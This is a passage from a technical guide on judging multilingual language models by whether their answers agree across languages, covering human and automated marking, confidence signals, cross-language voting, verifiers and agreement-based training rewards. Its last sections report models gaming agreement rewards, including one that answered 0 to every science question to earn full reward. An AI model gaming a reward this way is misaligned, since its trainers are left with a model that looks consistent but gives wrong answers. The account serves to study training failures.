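Native speakers also disagreed with the automated marker about this failure. Their agreement with it, measured by Cohen's kappa (maximum 1), was 0.93 on whether an answer was correct but only 0.09 on whether a wrong answer involved a dropped part. A second group of native speakers then judged the same solutions. The two groups agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66 on the cases that both found clear, so people could apply the category. The original prompt had caused most of the disagreement,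 since Claude Sonnet 5's agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 when it received the same instructions as the human reviewers.

The languages in the sample also mattered. The speakers' results came back first for the six languages in which the models did best. In those six, the automated marker and the speakers found dropped parts at nearly the same rate (62% and 59%), but across all 11 languages the rates were 66% and 37%.

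Part of that gap came from a fault in the questions. In one problem, a man's dogs have "13 puppies with spots" each, but the Bengali and Chinese versions leave out the spots. The expected answer is 89%, but the mistranslated question supports 11%, and none of the 12 models gave the expected answer in either language. The automated marker usually labelled these reasoning errors, but one reviewer noticed the missing words without being asked to look for them. An audit should give markers space to report such faults.

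An evaluator who wants to make a claim about reasoning should have two speakers of the language read the full solutions for some of the answers that are correct and agree across languages. The speakers need a short definition of the fault they are looking for and an example of it. If a model reads the remaining solutions, it should receive the same instructions, and the evaluator should check its judgments against the speakers' judgments.

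### Translation quality as another proxy

A model's skill at translation can also indicate how well it handles a language when no test in that language exists. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* tested this idea on 14 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model translated English sentences, and automatic metrics scored the translations against human ones. The researchers compared these scores with the models' results on nine multilingual benchmarks.

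The paper gives its most detailed results for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. With the best metric, xCOMET, the median correlation between translation scores and benchmark results was 0.91. So if Phi-4 translates better into one language than another, it usually scores higher on tests in that language.

The relationship was weaker for arithmetic, with a median correlation of 0.72 on MGSM, and for local knowledge, with a median of 0.62 on INCLUDE, which tests knowledge in regional contexts. A correlation of 0.72 means translation quality accounts for only about half of the variation in MGSM scores between languages. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so the MGSM figure may not hold when people use them normally on arithmetic problems.

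Some of the high correlations should be treated with caution. Scores for translation and reading comprehension had a correlation of 0.94 across 115 languages, but the passages in the comprehension test come from FLORES-200, one of the collections used to test translation. Some other correlations are based on as few as three languages.

A translation score can help predict which languages a model will do poorly in, but it can't show which answers are right. Even if the score correlates with accuracy, it doesn't give the accuracy itself. Agreement between languages can be measured for individual answers to the evaluator's own questions, but a model can give the same wrong answer in several languages, which inflates agreement. Translation scores are less exposed to this problem because they depend on human translations, which exist for about 200 languages.

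The paper recommends using translation as a first screen, followed by proper tests where they are most needed. An evaluator responsible for 50 languages could use translation scores to decide which languages get the first few thousand human marks. Languages with poor scores are obvious candidates, but the sample should also include some with good scores, in case the model translates them well but reasons badly in them.

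### What a report should state

The FDA recommends that studies comparing two diagnostic tests publish the full table of results, describe the comparison method, and give confidence intervals. It also asks them to report fractions alongside percentages and to state how many results were left out. The table below applies these recommendations to the Swahili example, with invented details where the example gives none.

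| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, date, prompt, temperature and reasoning setting |
| Questions | 1,000 arithmetic problems, written in Swahili by teachers |
| Source of the translations | Separate translation system; a Swahili speaker checked 100 |
| Matching rule | Final numbers equal after removing currency signs and converting number formats |
| Missing answers | None in Swahili, 4 in English; counted as differing |
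| Agreement | 770/1,000 (77%) |
| Within-language agreement | 84% in Swahili and 92% in English, so at most 88% between them |
| Labelled sample | 100 of 770 matching and 100 of 230 differing answers, chosen at random; markers did not see the English answers |
| Precision of agreement | 90/100 (90%; 95% interval 83% to 94%) |
| Estimated Swahili accuracy | 76.2% (95% interval 71% to 81%) |

If possible, the report should also include the joint table of right and wrong answers in the two languages. This takes a little more marking, of the English answers in the differing pairs. If 50 of those 100 English answers are right, the estimated shares are 69.3% with both right, 7.7% shared errors, 6.9% rescues (only the other language right), 11.5% with only English right, and 4.6% with two different wrong answers. English accuracy is then about 81%.

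An evaluator without a labelled sample can complete only the first seven rows. They should then report the 77% as agreement with English and give no accuracy figure.

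## Flagging doubtful answers and choosing among answers by vote

A labelled sample can show that one in ten matching answers is wrong, but not which ones. Someone who sends Swahili answers to users, or who can pay a speaker to review a few hundred of them, needs a sign of whether each answer is doubtful. The simplest sign is a mismatch with the English answer. A more ambitious way to use agreement between languages is to ask the question in several of them and keep the answer that wins a vote.

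### Disagreement as a warning

A warning can fail in two ways. It can flag a right answer, which in this check happens only with a rescue, or it can leave a wrong answer unflagged, which happens only with a shared error. The table shows both kinds of failure for the two imaginary tests, World A and World B, and for the Iranian doctoral exam results.

| | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that get flagged |
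|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 30 of 100 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| World B | 30 of 100 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 27 of 57 (47%) |
| GPT-5, Persian | 72 of 433 | 44 of 72 (61%) | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Persian | 109 of 433 | 71 of 109 (65%) | 71 of 124 (57%) |

A reviewer who read only the flagged answers would miss more than half of the errors in World B and in GPT-5's Persian answers.

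An early system of this kind, Rowen, used disagreement to decide when a model should look something up. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, built it on ChatGPT, then gpt-3.5-turbo. It works in four steps:

1. The model reasons through the question and gives a first answer.
2. It rewords the question in six ways, answers each version in English, translates each into Chinese and answers it again.
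3. It judges whether each English answer means the same as its Chinese counterpart. The share of the six pairs that match is the consistency score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the program searches the web and the model revises its first answer. Otherwise the first answer stands.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% for plain ChatGPT to 74.0% on 500 yes/no questions from StrategyQA, which need several steps of reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that an automated judge accepted rose from 47.9% to 57.4%. Much of this gain must come from the web search. A competing method that measured doubt by sampling repeatedly in one language reached 71.0% and 55.1%, so switching to Chinese added perhaps two or three points.

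Adding a comparison with a second model, Qwen-Max, gave the best results, 75.6% and 59.3%. Even this version was a mediocre detector, correctly classifying answers as sound or doubtful 73.0% of the time on StrategyQA and 59.0% on TruthfulQA. If the first answers were about as good as plain ChatGPT's, a program that flagged every TruthfulQA answer would have been right 52% of the time. Rowen would miss errors caused by misconceptions that circulate in both English and Chinese, which may be why it detected so few errors.

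Ding and colleagues added the second language because checks within one language fail when a model repeats the same wrong answer. A second language makes that failure rarer, but when the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages, Rowen never runs the search that might have corrected it. Such a system should also run the search on a random sample of matching answers and record how often it overturns them.

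Disagreement can instead trigger another attempt. Fu and Lu did this with models that judge whether a proposed answer is correct. The judge translates the item into other languages, gives a verdict and a reason in each, and uses all of them when it tries again, for up to three rounds. The process stops when more than 80% of the pairs of verdicts match. With four languages, all the verdicts must match, because one differing verdict lowers the figure to 50%.

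With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, accuracy on Wino-X, a test of what a pronoun refers to, rose from 67.0% to 72.9%. Reconsidering in only one language raised it to 68.8%, so most of the gain depended on seeing the conflicting verdicts. Stronger judges improved too. On XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, GPT-4.1 went from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 85.5% to 88.6%. However, the process stops immediately when the verdicts are unanimous, even if they are wrong.

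### Confidence signals that don't depend on agreement

To catch a shared error, a signal must be able to differ between two matching answers, one right and one wrong. Several signals read the model's confidence in a single answer and so could do this in principle:

- the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer;
- the confidence it states when asked for a number from 0 to 100;
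- P(True), the probability it gives to the word "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true;
- a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states and predicts whether the answer is right.

Such a signal is usually measured by its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. If the signal only flags an answer or leaves it alone, the AUROC is the average of the share of right answers left alone and the share of wrong answers flagged. Flagging GPT-5's Persian exam answers when they don't match its English ones leaves 92% of the right answers alone and flags 49% of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.70.

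A probe normally needs labelled answers in each language. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested whether a probe trained on one language works in others. For two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they trained the probe only on French answers that GPT-4.1 models had marked right or wrong. The probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all the layers and converts it into a probability. They then applied it unchanged to five other languages. The table compares it with the other signals for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of short factual questions.

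| Signal (AUROC) | Spanish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on French | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The probe worked about as well in Spanish as in French, where it also scored 0.82. It was much weaker in Japanese, the language least like French, although it scored 0.72 there on a second test. Ranking answers by the probability of their words worked nearly as well or better and needed no labels. But those probabilities were far too high or too low, differing from the true accuracy in these three languages by 56 to 62 points on average, compared with 16 to 20 for the probe. Word probabilities are therefore enough for picking out the least certain tenth of the answers to review, but the probe gives a better estimate of how likely each answer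 is to be right.

These results come from a small model, Qwen3 8B, on a hard test. The model answered only 12% to 26% of the MKQA questions correctly, depending on the language, so the signals were mostly used to pick out a few right answers from many wrong ones. A probe also needs access to hidden states, which companies that sell models through an interface do not provide.

P(True) did badly here, scoring 0.30 in Spanish, which means that right answers usually received lower scores than wrong ones. It has done better with other models. *MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three of the signals in five languages on general questions. For GPT-3.5, P(True) and stated confidence averaged about 0.70 and word probabilities 0.65. For Llama 3.1 8B, word probabilities averaged 0.74 and the other two about 0.62. All three were weak on arithmetic, at 0.58 to 0.65 across the two models.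 This weakness matters less because wrong numbers seldom match by chance, so agreement is most informative on arithmetic.

An evaluator who uses P(True) must also choose the language of the instruction that asks whether the answer is true. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, varied this language separately from the language of the question and the language requested for the answer. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in six languages. For the same answers, changing only the language of the instruction moved the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to four points. Asking for the answer in the language of the question or of the instruction made P(True) better at separating right answers from wrong ones on two of the three tests.

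The size of the gap is a bigger problem than its movement. The gap averaged between 27 and 37 points on the three tests, so a P(True) of 0.8 from one of these models does not mean the answer has an 80% chance of being right. P(True) can still help to rank answers if the instruction stays in one language throughout.

Yeom and colleagues also show that an unreliable automated judge can easily distort a test of such signals. The judge they examined, M-Prometheus-14B, marked 66.0% of a sample of multiple-choice answers as correct, while human reviewers accepted 37.9%. Using the judge's labels, accuracy was only 4 percentage points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones, whereas matching the chosen option against the answer key gave a gap of 20 points.

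### Which signals can catch a shared error

| Signal | What it needs | Can it flag a shared error? |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the pivot | The question in a second language | No |
| Variation between samples in the target language | Several samples | Only if the wrong answer is unstable |
| Word probabilities, stated confidence or P(True) | Extra output from the same model | Only if the model is less confident than usual |
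| Probe | Hidden states, and labels in at least one language | Only if the hidden states differ from those for right answers |
| A second model | Another answer | Only if that model does not make the same mistake |
| Search or a reference work | A lookup for matching answers too | Yes, if the source is right |

Suppose a model skips the muffins in Janet's problem by accident and answers 26 in both languages. Its confidence may well be lower than usual, since another sample might have counted them. If the model has instead learned a false fact from thousands of web pages, its confidence will probably be high in both languages, and only an outside source or a person will expose the error.

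The published AUROC figures cover all answers. They are likely to be lower for only the answers that match across languages, because a model's confidence tends to be high when its answers match, whether or not they are correct. An evaluator can check this by calculating the AUROC for the matching answers alone on a labelled test.

Even a modestly informative confidence score would save reviewers' time. In the worked example with 1,000 Swahili questions, about 77 of the 770 matching answers were wrong. Suppose the score flags half of these and 15% of the right ones. A reviewer would then read about 143 answers and find 39 errors, compared with 14 in a random selection of the same size. The other 38 errors would go unflagged, so reviewers would still need the random sample to estimate accuracy.

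### A vote that three languages get wrong

The simplest vote takes one answer from each language and keeps the most common. Suppose five languages answer Janet's problem as follows.

| English | German | French | Swahili | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 18 | 18 |

The first three all price the eggs she uses instead of those she sells. The vote returns 14 by three to two, replacing the correct Swahili answer with a wrong one, and an evaluator without the answer key sees an ordinary majority. Comparing Swahili with English would at least have produced a mismatch, which would have warned the evaluator.

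How often this happens depends on how often the model gives the same wrong answer in several languages. At one extreme, errors in the five languages are independent and no two wrong answers match. At the other, the English, German and French answers are always the same, so the other two languages can never outvote them. The table gives the accuracy of the vote, with ties going to the English answer.

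| Accuracy of each language | Independent errors | Three identical, three votes | Three identical, one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five 70% | 97% | 70% | 85% |
| English, German and French 80%; Swahili and Japanese 40% | 97% | 80% | 83% |

In the middle column, the vote is exactly as accurate as English alone but takes five times as much computation. Counting the three languages as one voter recovers part of the benefit, even when the other two are much weaker, as long as English breaks ties.

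Real languages lie between these extremes. German hidden states on MGSM stayed close to the English ones even on problems the models could not solve, so English and German are likely to share errors. With a labelled test, an evaluator can count how often each pair of languages gives the same wrong answer and merge the pairs that do so most often. Without labels, the evaluator cannot tell whether two languages often agree because they share errors or because both are right.

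Each language also needs a separate run. When Diskind and colleagues had a model work through several languages in a single reply, its answer stayed the same across languages in 99% of cases, so a vote would have counted one answer several times.

### What voting has achieved

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency*, tested a vote over all 11 languages of MGSM with Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google. They translate a question into each language (MGSM already supplies the translations), have the model solve each version, and return the most frequent answer. Voting over one answer per language gave 90.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for voting over ten English answers. The gain over voting within any other single language was larger, since those votes ranged from 73.6% in Telugu to 87.6% in Spanish.

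The advantage over English is seven questions out of 250, which is small compared with the difference between two of the paper's experiments on the same test. Gemma2-9B's vote over ten English answers scored only 71.6% in the earlier experiment, and Yu and colleagues attribute that experiment's lower figures to a different function for extracting answers.

Accuracy levelled off as more answers were added. It peaked at 92.0% after 24 answers and ended at 91.6% after 110, ten from each language, a fall of only one question. Yu and colleagues also computed the accuracy of every possible set of languages. The best pair, English and Russian, reached 90.8%, the best set of six reached 92.1%, and all 11 together reached 91.3%. They infer that some languages harm the vote. This could be true, but they used the same 250 questions to pick the best sets from about 2,000 candidates and to measure their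 accuracy, and the best six beat all 11 by only two questions.

A vote across languages should be compared with a vote in the best single language, because that is what it would replace. On CMATH, a Chinese arithmetic test, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 86.8% by voting among ten answers split between Chinese and English. This was 9.5 points better than voting among ten English answers but only 1.0 point better than voting among ten Chinese ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more over its stronger language, English, rising from 87.5% to 90.3%.

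Voting has done worse on harder questions. In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GPQA, the graduate-level science test, in 17 languages to measure how often at least one of several answers was right and how often the answer chosen by vote was right. The table gives both percentages for sets of four answers, averaged over many random choices of four languages or four English attempts.

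| Model | At least one right, English four times | At least one right, four languages | Vote, English four times | Vote, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4 | 70.2 | 49.8 | 48.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.3 | 75.5 | 62.9 | 60.0 |

For all three models, using four languages made it more likely that at least one answer was right but less likely that voting selected it. With all 17 languages, at least one answer was right on about 90% of the questions, roughly double the accuracy of a single answer. Gao and colleagues conclude that using multiple languages could improve accuracy considerably, but that current ways of choosing among the answers don't achieve this.

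The first half of that conclusion needs a caution because GPQA questions have four options, and a model that guessed at random would hit the right one at least once in four attempts 68% of the time, or in 17 attempts 99% of the time. More scattered answers can therefore include the right one more often by chance alone. The share of questions with at least one right answer also rose from about 90% to nearly 100% on MGSM, where the answers are numbers and guessing would not help, so some of the potential is real. But an evaluator should not treat that share on multiple-choice questions as accuracy that a better vote could reach.

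The vote matched or beat repeated English with the best four languages but fell behind with a random or poor set, and identifying the best set requires labels. Gao and colleagues also found that the vote grew worse as they added languages, because the right answer often came from only a few of them. Their curve exaggerates this decline because it shows the best result at each size, and there are 2,380 ways to choose four languages out of 17 but only one way to choose all 17.

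Voting across languages can make yes/no verdicts less accurate. When Fu and Lu used Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, the vote scored 49.0% on XCOPA and 50.4% on Wino-X, which is close to chance. A single verdict in the original language was right 58.6% and 67.0% of the time, respectively.

### Choosing only among answers the target language has given

Zhou and colleagues use the other languages more cautiously. For a Japanese question, they sample eight answers each in Japanese, English and Chinese. The English and Chinese answers can influence which Japanese answer is chosen, but cannot add a new one.

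Suppose the eight Japanese answers to Janet's problem are 14 four times, 18 three times and 26 once. A vote among the Japanese answers alone would choose 14. The English answers are 18 seven times and 14 once, and the Chinese answers are 18 six times and 16 twice. Across the other two languages, 18 appears 13 times and 14 only once, so the rule switches to 18. It could not have chosen 16, because no Japanese sample gave that answer.

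The rule can help only with questions on which the right answer is among the eight samples but loses the vote. The *selection gap* is the share of such questions. Within a language, it equals the accuracy of a perfect chooser, which is right whenever any of the eight answers is right, minus the accuracy of the ordinary majority vote.

Zhou and colleagues measured this gap on MGSM in English, Japanese and Chinese, 750 questions in all.

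| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote within each language | 86.7% | 77.6% |
| Questions in the selection gap | 38 | 87 |
| Corrected by the rule | 24 | 71 |
| Made wrong by the rule | 3 | 3 |
| Share of the gap closed | 21 of 38 (55%) | 68 of 87 (78%) |
| Accuracy with the rule | 89.5% | 86.7% |

In Japanese alone, the rule closed 63% of the gap for Qwen3-8B and 88% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also raised Qwen3-8B's Japanese accuracy from 47.8% to 66.3% on 483 harder problems from MATH-500. A stricter version, which switches only if both other languages support the new answer, kept 22 of Qwen3-8B's 24 corrections on MGSM and reduced the new errors from three to two.

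This is good evidence that agreement between languages helps identify which of a model's own answers is right, but weaker evidence that the rule is the best way to answer Japanese questions. Qwen3-8B's ordinary English vote on MATH-500 scored 75.4%, nine points above the improved Japanese figure. Someone who already has the English version of a problem and needs only the number would do better with the English answer. The rule is more useful when users need a solution written in Japanese, because every answer it selects comes with one. Zhou and colleagues present the rule as a way to diagnose why Japanese scores are low, and their results do show that many of the errors come from choosing badly among the samples.

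The rule can still select a wrong answer when the same error appears in several languages. If the right answer is 18, and seven of the eight Japanese answers are 18 and one is 14, the rule may select 14 when that is the most common answer in both English and Chinese. This can't happen if all eight Japanese answers are 18, because the rule chooses only among the Japanese answers.

### When the right answer is in the minority

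Unlike arithmetic, which can be learned in any language, a local fact may appear mainly in one. ECLeKTic tests facts of this kind. A model may recall such a fact only in the language it read it in, and make the same default guess in the others. Asked where the Argentine lawyer Stiglitz studied, for example, a model might correctly answer La Plata in Spanish but answer Buenos Aires in most other languages, so a vote would choose the wrong answer.

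Sometimes the model gives no answer in the other languages. Diskind and colleagues asked in Japanese which company had built a certain district. When the model worked through English, it misread the name as "Prikon" and answered that no information was available. When it chose which language to work in, it identified the name as Spanish and gave the right company, Preconsa.

They compared two ways of settling such conflicts, both of which have a model read the answers from all the languages and choose one. In the majority version, they tell the model to pick the most frequent answer. In the minority-aware version, they tell it that the majority may be wrong, that answers in some languages may draw on better knowledge of the subject, and that it must justify its choice. The table shows how many points each version gained over answering directly in the language of the question.

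| | Majority vote | Minority-aware choice |
|---|---|---|
| Widely known facts (CLIKE) | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| Local facts (ECLeKTic) | 15.3 | 16.0 |

The direction of the differences fits the explanation, since the minority-aware choice does better only where the right answer is likely to be rare. But the differences are tiny, and on the local facts the difference is only as large as the standard error of each accuracy, about 0.7 points. Both methods also miss many right answers that some language gave. Even on widely known facts, at least one language was right on 86% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on 72%.

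Choosing the language well seems to help more than changing how the votes are counted. On the local facts, when the model first considered where the fact came from and chose its working language accordingly, a single attempt was right 53.1% of the time. A majority vote over the full set of languages was right 53.4% of the time but takes many times as much computation. Thirteen of these single attempts, followed by a minority-aware choice among their answers, reached 59.3%. Xue and colleagues similarly found that asking questions about one country's culture or geography in that country's language gave the most accurate answers and the most reliable confidence scores.

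An evaluator can first sort the questions by topic. For a question about Thai geography, the Thai answer deserves more than one vote, and a mismatch between the Thai and English answers is a weaker sign of error than usual.

### Scoring answers instead of counting them

A trained *verifier* estimates the probability that each written solution is right. It can select a single correct answer over four matching wrong ones, which counting votes cannot do. In the five-language example, a good verifier would give low probabilities to the English, German and French solutions because they apply the price to the wrong eggs.

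In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for arithmetic. They translated about 7,500 GSM8K training problems into eight languages, had three open models solve them, and labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the answer key. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on about 88,000 solutions, half of them wrong. On MGSM, they used the verifier to score one solution from each of the eight languages and kept the highest-scoring one.

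| Model | One English answer | Vote within a language, average | Verifier within a language, average | Verifier across languages | At least one of the eight right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 84.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2% | 74.4% | 81.3% | 92.4% | 96.4% |

The comparison with the within-language columns overstates the method's advantage, because those columns average results over eight languages, including weak ones, while the verifier across languages always has an English solution to choose from. When the verifier chose among several English solutions instead, the mixture of languages did better only if the number of samples was small. Rajaee and colleagues suggest that a large set of English solutions already covers most of the useful lines of reasoning.

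Training the verifier requires an answer key for thousands of similar problems, though not for the ones being tested. Because the training labels come from final answers, a solution that reaches the right answer of 18 by wrongly adding 16 and 2 counts as correct. The researchers left out Swahili, Bengali and Telugu because the models and the verifier handled them poorly. An evaluator using one of these languages would first have to test the verifier on labelled solutions in that language.

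An untrained model is a poor judge of which answer is right. Gao and colleagues had their three models compare their own answers to GPQA questions in pairs and keep the overall winner. Llama-3.1-70B scored 39.3% this way, compared with 50.2% for a simple vote over the same human-translated questions. The models' choices depended more on an answer's language than on whether it was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose the English answer 42% of the time when it was right and 39% when it was wrong, but chose the Thai answer only 7% of the time when it was right. A judge with that preference would usually reject a correct Thai answer in favor of a wrong English one.

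## Training a model to agree with itself across languages

Training on agreement makes a model more likely to give answers that match across languages, whereas votes and verifiers only choose among answers it has already given. This is the hardest test of agreement as a stand-in for correctness, because the reward is the same whether the matching answer is right or wrong. A model can increase its reward by correcting its Swahili mistakes, but also by repeating its English mistakes in Swahili or by answering 0 to every question in both languages.

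### Rewarding a match with the English answer

Zhao and colleagues train a model in two stages. In the first, they fine-tune it on worked solutions, so that it learns to translate a question into English and then solve it in the original language. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. An attempt at a Swahili question has four steps:

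1. The model writes an English translation of the question, then answers in Swahili.
2. A program extracts the translation and gives it to the model as a new question, which the model answers in English.
3. The program compares the two final answers. A match earns 1, a mismatch 0.1 and a format error 0.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model, with a small penalty for moving too far from the first-stage version.

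To test this reward, Zhao and colleagues kept the first stage and replaced the second with training on gold labels. The table gives average accuracy on MGSM in English and nine other languages.

| Model | Untrained | First stage only | Agreement reward added | Gold-label reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.0% | 46.5% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 57.8% | 64.7% | 66.9% | 67.9% |
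| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 61.8% | 70.5% | 72.4% | 73.0% |

The agreement reward worked about as well as gold labels. Each average covers 2,500 answers, so even the one-point difference for Llama is 25 answers. On MSVAMP, the other arithmetic test, Mistral scored 3.7 points higher with the agreement reward than with gold labels, and the other two models' scores differed by at most half a point.

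However, most of the improvement came from the first stage, which used solutions already checked for correctness. The agreement reward added 6.0 points for Mistral and about 2 for each of the other models, but it did not help in every language. Llama's accuracy in Thai fell from 61.2% to 59.6%, whereas using gold labels instead raised it to 65.6%.

The choice of questions also favoured training on agreement. Zhao and colleagues took solutions written by another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and kept only examples with correct answers before dividing them between the two stages. The second stage did not use those answers as rewards, but a small model had already solved its questions, so the English answers were probably right more often than usual. When the researchers took the second-stage questions from a different arithmetic collection, NumGLUE, Mistral reached only 48.1% on MGSM, 1.6 points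 above the first stage alone. Llama and DeepSeekMath did nearly as well as before, at 67.0% and 71.6%.

Mistral's accuracy in English, the pivot language, also rose during the second stage, from 53.6% to 63.2%, so the other languages were not limited to the accuracy English had at the start of training.

### Rewarding common answers

Elhady and colleagues train the model without worked solutions. They start with 1,000 English questions from GSM8K, without the answers, and have the model translate them into the other languages. The model answers each version 32 times. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of its share of a reference set, which can be the answers in the same language, in English, or in all languages combined. An answer that makes up the whole set earns 0, and rarer answers earn more negative rewards.

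Suppose the model answers Janet's problem in only two languages, with these results:

| Answer | Share in Swahili | Share in English | Reward, Swahili reference | Reward, English reference | Reward, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 90% | −0.92 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| 14 | 60% | 10% | −0.51 | −2.30 | −1.05 |

Training favours the Swahili answer with the higher reward. That answer is 14 with the Swahili reference, so the existing mistake becomes more common, and 18 with either of the other references. If 90% of the English answers had been 14, all three references would have favoured the mistake.

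The next table gives average MGSM accuracy for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

| Model | Untrained | Same-language reference | English reference | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.1% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2% | 48.8% | 61.0% | 59.6% |

The 7B model trained with the same-language reward scored roughly the same as a majority vote over 32 answers from the untrained model, which scored 50.8%. Training with the English reference scored about ten points higher than that vote. It also scored 1.4 points higher than training with the all-language reference, perhaps because the model was much more accurate in English (78.6%) than in any other language, as Elhady and colleagues suggest. A 14B model trained with the all-language reference improved from 55.2% to 76.9%.

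Accuracy fell in some languages. With the all-language reference, the 7B model fell from 19.8% to 17.6% in Swahili, and the 1.5B model fell from 52.4% to 50.3% in English. The English reference raised the 1.5B model's English score to 57.8%, so its drop with the all-language reference may have come from giving equal weight to answers in languages where it does poorly, such as Swahili and Telugu, in which it solved under 5% of the problems. The largest drop is harder to explain: the 7B model's English accuracy fell from 78.6% to 66.0% with the same-language reward.

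Even with the English answer as the reference, the 7B model scored only 20.0% in Swahili. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes gives, and the model may have failed all 32 attempts at many Swahili questions. It may also have mistranslated questions into Swahili, so that the English answer was for a different problem.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. The untrained 7B model scored 37.4% in Russian and 40.2% in Spanish but 54.8% in Thai, which is surprising because far more training text is available in Russian and Spanish. After training, it scored 76.0% in Russian. A marking program that misread some of the original answers could produce this pattern, because rewarding identical final answers also teaches a model to write them in a uniform way. Normalizing both sets of answers and marking them again would show how much of the gain is real. Accuracy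 also rose on three harder tests, but by less. For example, the 7B model improved from 24.6% to 28.9% on a multilingual version of GPQA.

### Why the pivot has to be right

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed rewards that a model derives from its own answers. They studied agreement within one language, but their formula can also describe a reward for matching a pivot. If the rewarded answer has probability *s*, a full update raises it to

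*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*),

where *k* is larger when the training allows the model to change more. In other words, the update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by *k*. A real training step moves only part of the way.

Suppose that on each question the model has a 60% chance of giving the right Swahili answer. When its English answer is wrong, it has a 20% chance of giving the same wrong answer in Swahili. Training keeps the English answers fixed and multiplies the odds of the matching Swahili answer by 32. If the English answer is right, the probability of the right Swahili answer rises from 60% to 98%. If the English answer is wrong, the probability of repeating the mistake in Swahili rises from 20% to 89%, and the probability of the right Swahili answer falls from 60% to 8%.

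The table shows the results for whole tests, with the value before training first.

| English accuracy | Swahili accuracy | Agreement | Precision of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% → 80% | 52% → 96% | 92% → 82% |
| 50% | 60% → 53% | 40% → 93% | 75% → 52% |
| 20% | 60% → 26% | 28% → 91% | 43% → 22% |

Agreement rises above 90% in every row, but Swahili accuracy improves only in the first. Swahili breaks even when English accuracy is about 58%, close to Swahili's initial 60%. Training towards the pivot therefore helps if the pivot is more accurate than the target language on the training questions. English is usually more accurate on arithmetic, but may not be on questions about Tanzanian villages or Thai geography.

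Even in the first row, where training works, the precision of agreement falls. Before training, Swahili answers matched right English answers three times as often as wrong ones. After training, they match 98% of right English answers and 89% of wrong ones, so a match adds little evidence that the English answer is right.

### When the reward stops helping

The most detailed evidence on longer training comes from a study of agreement within one language. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority answer among the model's own attempts. At first, accuracy on three competition tests rose at least as fast as it did with gold labels. Then it fell while the reward continued to rise. Adjusting the training settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the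 data.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 steps of training on majority votes, Qwen2.5-3B answered science questions with 0 regardless of their content. In one example, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward. A model that answered 0 in every language would likewise receive the maximum reward for agreement between languages.

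Most models do not fail so visibly, and an unusually fast rise in agreement can be an earlier sign of trouble. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems. The share of the model's attempts that gave the most common answer rose much faster when the reward came from votes than from gold labels.

He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, to see whether such rewards correct mistakes. This experiment rewarded confidence instead of agreement with a majority vote. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

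Difficult questions are therefore the most dangerous to train on. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer was wrong much more often on harder tests. Training only on easy questions avoids some of the damage. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model trained on the easiest part of a data set did not collapse, even after three passes. But its attempts already agreed on nearly all of these questions, so the reward gave it little to learn from.

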